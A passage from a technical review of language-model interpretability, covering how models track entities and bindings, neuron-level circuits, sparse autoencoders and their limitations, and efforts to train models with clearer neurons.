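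$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve, so the positional signal also reaches neighbouring groups. In the full model, the weights for the other two mechanisms also vary with the group.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to Gemma's own probabilities, the mixture scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a model that always picks the exact position. The 0.44 understates the role of position, since even assigning equal probabilities to every group scored 0.50. A model with only the bell-curve positional signal scored 0.69 to 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from letting the position be imprecise.

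### Updating when the question arrives

None of these experiments involved moving objects. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps an up-to-date record of what is in every box. They trained linear classifiers on the residual vector at the last token. Classifiers trained to predict where each mentioned object was were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Classifiers trained only to predict whether an object was in the box being asked about reached nearly 90%, with chance at about 50%. The full record could exist in a form that a linear classifier can't read, but information about the one box is evidently far more readily available.

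Earlier states of that box also did not appear in earlier layers, as they would if the model applied the operations one after another. The model seems to gather the sentences about a box in parallel once that box is specified. This makes removals difficult to track. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks a removed object with a "remove tag" that lowers the object's score regardless of which box it came from. They predicted that this would cause errors in three situations the original test leaves out. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

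| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and one pill is removed | 56 | 27 |
| A removed peach goes back into a different box | 62 | 1 |

In the smaller model, erasing the tag at the object's token corrected 66%, 73% and 24% of these errors, at the best layer for each. The last figure is low, which makes sense because putting the peach back also requires getting the order of events right.

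Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S holds a sock, and the boxes swap contents. When asked about Box R, the model redirects the lookup to the place where the text first mentioned the sock, and it does not seem to rewrite both bindings. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random heads.

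Changing the binding information in the query vectors of one group of attention heads switched which pair they attended to most in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Making the matching change to the keys largely cancelled this effect. It did not do so in two Llama models, where the binding information seemed to be mainly in the keys. The main version of the test used only one swap, and Oh and Demberg note that the circuit may leave out backup components.

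Attention patterns alone would not have been enough to find these heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected heads in Pythia 1B for attending to the right city in a binding task, but the selected heads made the model worse at the task. They mostly attended to the start of the text.

### What is left for single neurons

MLP neurons could still detect "remove", write the remove tag, or help turn a retrieved vector into a word. Tang and colleagues looked for the specific circuit behind removal but did not find it, so any neurons that write the tag have not been identified.

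One informal project, about 20 hours of work on Gemma-2-2B, reports neurons with stable roles such as "entity tracking" and "answer-slot gating". It compared the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the same prompt about San Francisco, and ranked neurons by their change in activation multiplied by the gradient, much as Yoon and colleagues did for negation. Copying the top layer 19 neurons' activations from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. The write-up's summary attributes this to a single neuron, but its detailed account describes changes at several positions and estimates that the neuron supplied 70% to 80% of the predicted effect.

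A large effect is unsurprising, because the ranking is based on an estimate of that effect. More importantly, Dallas is in Texas in every text, so the prompt requires recalling facts rather than tracking entities. Silencing the neuron with the clearest answer-slot pattern, which is active at "is" just before the answer, changed the odds between "Austin" and "Dallas" by only about 15%, and the direction of the effect depended on which alternative word "Austin" was compared with. The author calls the results exploratory and is unsure how far they generalise. The method is a reasonable way to find candidate neurons, but the results are not evidence that a neuron holds a changing state.

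Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied a similar question more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. This is better evidence that neurons can have definite roles, but it again concerns facts learned in training.

The strongest neuron-level evidence about a changing state comes from OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. In a typical rule, a square is empty, the next square along a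 diagonal holds an opponent's piece, and the one after that holds the player's own, so a move to the empty square is legal.

To test the rules, the researchers zeroed the neurons for one such pattern. On the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore affect the prediction, but the model usually had other ways to predict the move.

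Othello is unusually well suited to neurons with fixed roles. Every game has the same 64 squares, each with three possible states, so a rule about particular squares always means the same thing. Even so, earlier work showed that the state of the whole board can be read from directions in the residual stream. The layer 5 neurons seem to compute other features from that state rather than store it.

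### Why a fixed neuron suits the job badly

An MLP neuron has a fixed output vector, so a neuron for "the apple is in Box 2" would be useful only in stories where that happens, and every other pairing would need its own neuron. The 100 objects and seven boxes in Tang and colleagues' data allow 700 pairings. Ten thousand objects and a thousand places would allow 10 million, about twice the number of neurons in GPT-3, for just one relation. Sharing neurons between pairings would reduce the number needed, but the model would still have to handle pairings it had never seen in training. Binding vectors avoid these problems because the same few vectors work for any object and any box.

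Tracking an entity with a single neuron is also difficult because each activation belongs to one position in the text. A neuron that is active at "apple" can affect a later question only if attention copies its output to that later position, as part of a vector. The LSTM's number units, by contrast, could hold a value from word to word, and they had to store only singular or plural.

This argument is much stronger against neurons for particular pairings than against neurons for slots. A slot neuron, such as one that fired on whatever belonged to the second pair, would be useful in every text, and such neurons might write the binding vectors.

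A modified version of Feng and Steinhardt's swap could test this. Researchers would exchange the activation of one neuron, chosen on other texts, between "France" and "Thailand", instead of exchanging whole binding vectors. If the answers reversed almost as reliably as with whole vectors, including with new names, objects and sentence structures, that neuron would be carrying the binding for two pairs. Lists of 20 pairs would be a harder test, because the neuron would need 20 distinguishable levels of activation. Success on these lists would be strong evidence against the argument, but nobody appears to have published either experiment.

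## Neurons compared with learned features

Many of the signals in the earlier sections, including those for sentiment, negation and binding, lie along directions that no single neuron matches. Researchers usually had to decide what such a direction should represent before they could find it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without that decision, which makes it the main alternative to studying neurons one at a time.

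### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, such as those of one MLP layer. Its encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of feature activations,

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big),$$

and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one per feature, each of length 1:

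$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W_e$ and the two constant vectors to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero on any given input.

The pentagon network shows why the penalty matters. Suppose an SAE has learned the five directions and receives the vector $(1, 0)$, which is feature A alone. It can rebuild this vector from A with an activation of 1, or from B and E with an activation of 1.62 each, since their components along the second axis cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. The SAE can therefore separate features that share both axes. Many newer SAEs replace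 the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

### People's ratings of features and neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096.

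One member of the team rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and scored each part of the range separately, which avoids the main weakness of looking only at top examples. A high score required a specific explanation that fitted both the activations and the effect on the next token. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

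This difference is large, but it comes from a single rater who was on the team. The researchers also left out 460 features that never or almost never became active. The model had only 512 neurons, so it may have had to use each one for more purposes than a larger model would.

The team tested a few features more thoroughly, choosing ones that were easy to define. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron whose activity correlated best with this feature responded to many non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of the mix. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Together, these results are good evidence that the feature is selective for Arabic script and that the model uses it.

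### Error, splitting and absorption

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it lost only 5.5%. Researchers who trace a computation through SAE features have to add an error term for what the SAE misses, and that term has no interpretation.

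The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Each narrower feature can be meaningful, but the number of base64 features depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

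Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one direction represents politicians and a second, perpendicular to it, represents what is specific to Barack Obama. A mention of Obama contains both, so an SAE that keeps them separate needs two features with an activation of 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could instead learn a single Obama feature that points halfway between the two directions. An activation of $\sqrt{2}$ would rebuild the same vector at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The politician feature would no longer fire on Obama, although it would still fire on other politicians. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature occurs only with another.

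Unlike a model's neurons, which are the same for everyone who studies it, an SAE's features also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in SAEs with different starting weights. SAEs with the penalty described above were more stable across starting weights than a popular type that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a definitive list of the model's features.

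### Features of random networks

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should produce much worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had a language model describe the features. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens described earlier. Features from random models often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

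The features themselves differed. In the random models, most fired on only one or a few distinct tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Even a random network usually gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a real feature for the word "file" in it. That feature is easy to describe, but it reveals nothing about what a model learns in training. Bricken and colleagues had found the same kind of single-token features after shuffling their small model's weights, and could make little sense of the other features.

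In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

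On activations from Gemma 2 2B, they compared normal SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did as well or better at editing facts. However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still lets a direction have a learned component of up to

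$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so learning could account for much of a component of 0.6.

SAEs with fixed random directions are a better comparison. One of these matched a normal SAE at finding single features that predicted a topic or language, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will predict almost any label by chance. But fixing the directions lowered the score for editing facts from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and the explained variance in another type of SAE from 0.85 to 0.58. The learned directions therefore matter, although some common tests barely detect the difference. The researchers criticize how SAEs are evaluated but do not reject the method.

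### An agreement circuit made of neurons

Even imperfect features could be preferable to neurons if they explained a model's behavior more simply. Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could account for the model's choice between two verb forms.

Let $m$ be the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit set to its average. In $\varnothing$, every component under study is at its average. Then

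$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the score difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything averaged. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 1.4 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness measures whether it is necessary. Completeness would also reveal backup elsewhere in the model.

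Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, which made neurons look worse than they are. In Llama, each layer's 14,336 neurons write to 4,096 output coordinates. One neuron can affect all of them, so preserving its effect may require keeping thousands of coordinates. The nonlinearity also gives the activations a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

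SAE features still had a small advantage because of how the components were chosen. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, the step-by-step scoring method from the search for knowledge neurons. They started each neuron from its value in a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent" instead of "The parents", rather than from zero. This method's estimates can be noisy in deep models.

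They then tried RelP, which computes a neuron's effect in a simplified copy of the model. For a given input, the copy holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity constant. A gated neuron then becomes a product $a = s\,p\,q$, where $s$ is constant and $p$ and $q$ are the two inputs. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results counts the activation twice:

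$$p\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial p} + q\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial q} = 2spq = 2a.$$

RelP therefore halves the gradients at this step. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (less than 0.05%) were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with SAE features disappeared. The researchers chose each circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Neurons also did nearly as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

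These circuits are more complex than the figure of 200 suggests. The test covers only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb remain intact. The sentences all come from four templates, and the same neuron counts separately at each position. To trace how the top 1,000 neurons affect one another with more than 80% faithfulness, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections. The SAEs in the comparison were trained on the MLP outputs, so the study doesn't show how neurons compare with SAE features learned directly from the activations.

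### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model can first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve Austin as its capital. An earlier Anthropic study had found learned features for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues looked for neurons with the same roles.

Their method found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer, not counting 12 that the researchers removed by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every task. The researchers picked 23 of the 257 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

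The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the groups have different effects. However, the researchers chose the neurons partly because the neurons' descriptions fitted the proposed explanation, and the other 234 neurons also contribute to the answer.

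Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of 50 questions about different cities, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This range is much more realistic than the factors of up to 200 used on entity neurons. The neuron clearly affects whether the model takes the final step from state to capital, but the experiment doesn't show what it does in other texts.

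### Why a sparse circuit doesn't imply monosemantic neurons

A circuit is sparse if a task depends on few neurons. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature across all text. Arora and colleagues provide strong evidence of sparse circuits, but this evidence doesn't establish whether the neurons are monosemantic, because a test on one task doesn't show what else those neurons do.

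In the pentagon network, the first axis responds to all five features, so it is as polysemantic as it could be. Suppose that only feature A ever occurs in a task, and the network has to report whether it is present. Feature A has a value of 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second, so the first axis is enough for the task. The circuit then has perfect faithfulness and completeness with a single unit, even though that unit is polysemantic.

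Some neurons in Llama may be similar. The table compares the roles that Arora and colleagues found for four neurons with descriptions based on a wide range of text. Many of these neurons have separate roles for positive and negative activations, so the table gives the relevant sign.

| Neuron | Role in the task | Description from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, 12136 (negative) | Recognising Dallas | Mainly Houston |
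| Layer 30, 8371 (positive) | Saying "Austin" | Words ending in "un" |
| Layer 28, 10436 (negative) | Addition, when the sum ends in 7 | Years ending in 7, in texts about US presidents or history |
| Layer 24, 8034 (positive) | Addition, when the tens digit is 6 | Lyndon B. Johnson and major historical events |

A mismatch doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because a language model wrote the descriptions, and such descriptions are often wrong or incomplete. Two roles that look different can also have something in common. For example, the third neuron seems to fire just before the final 7 of a year such as 2017, so its function in both history and arithmetic may be to predict "7".

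The agreement circuit contains a clearer example. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clear-cut, but seem to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Perhaps only the negative activations matter for the English task.

Monosemantic neurons don't guarantee sparse circuits either. If a model had a separate neuron for every plural noun, each could be perfectly selective, but agreement in general would depend on thousands of them.

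### Training models to have clearer neurons

Instead of interpreting the neurons of an existing model, researchers can try to train a model with clearer ones. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced softmax linear units, which replace the usual nonlinearity with

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Each neuron's activation now depends on the inputs to all the others in its layer. If four neurons receive inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an activation of about 3.8. If all four receive 1, each activation is only 0.25. This favours features that are concentrated in one neuron over features spread across many. In one-layer models of this kind, the researchers found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals.

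Bricken and colleagues later concluded that making activations sparse would not be enough to prevent polysemantic neurons. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. The table gives the average prediction error for two ways of using the neuron.

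| The neuron fires on | What the model can predict | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Certain after A; a one-in-three guess otherwise | $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ |
| A and B | A one-in-two guess in every case | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |

Because the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, ordinary language-model training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. SAEs largely avoid this problem because they are trained to minimise reconstruction error rather than prediction error.

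Yan and colleagues tried a gentler approach in Llama models, adding a small penalty for correlated activations while training on people's preferences between answers. The penalty improved performance on the preference task. But uncorrelated neurons aren't necessarily monosemantic. One neuron could respond to both French and baseball, and another to both negation and chemistry, without the neurons being correlated.

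The most thorough attempt so far makes the weights sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which makes a model less likely to spread a feature across many coordinates.

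The researchers compared circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with similar prediction error. The quotation-mark circuit needed only nine connections. Performance held up when the researchers set everything outside the circuits to its average value, but fell severely when they ablated the circuits.

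Unlike Arora and colleagues, they also checked what the quotation-mark circuit's components did across all the training data, and found that only some were monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, features were still often spread over several components that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike in an ordinary Pythia model, but that a single weight can take part in many circuits.

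Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones.

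They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed a residual coordinate for quotation mark type, then translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a coordinate that indicated whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.
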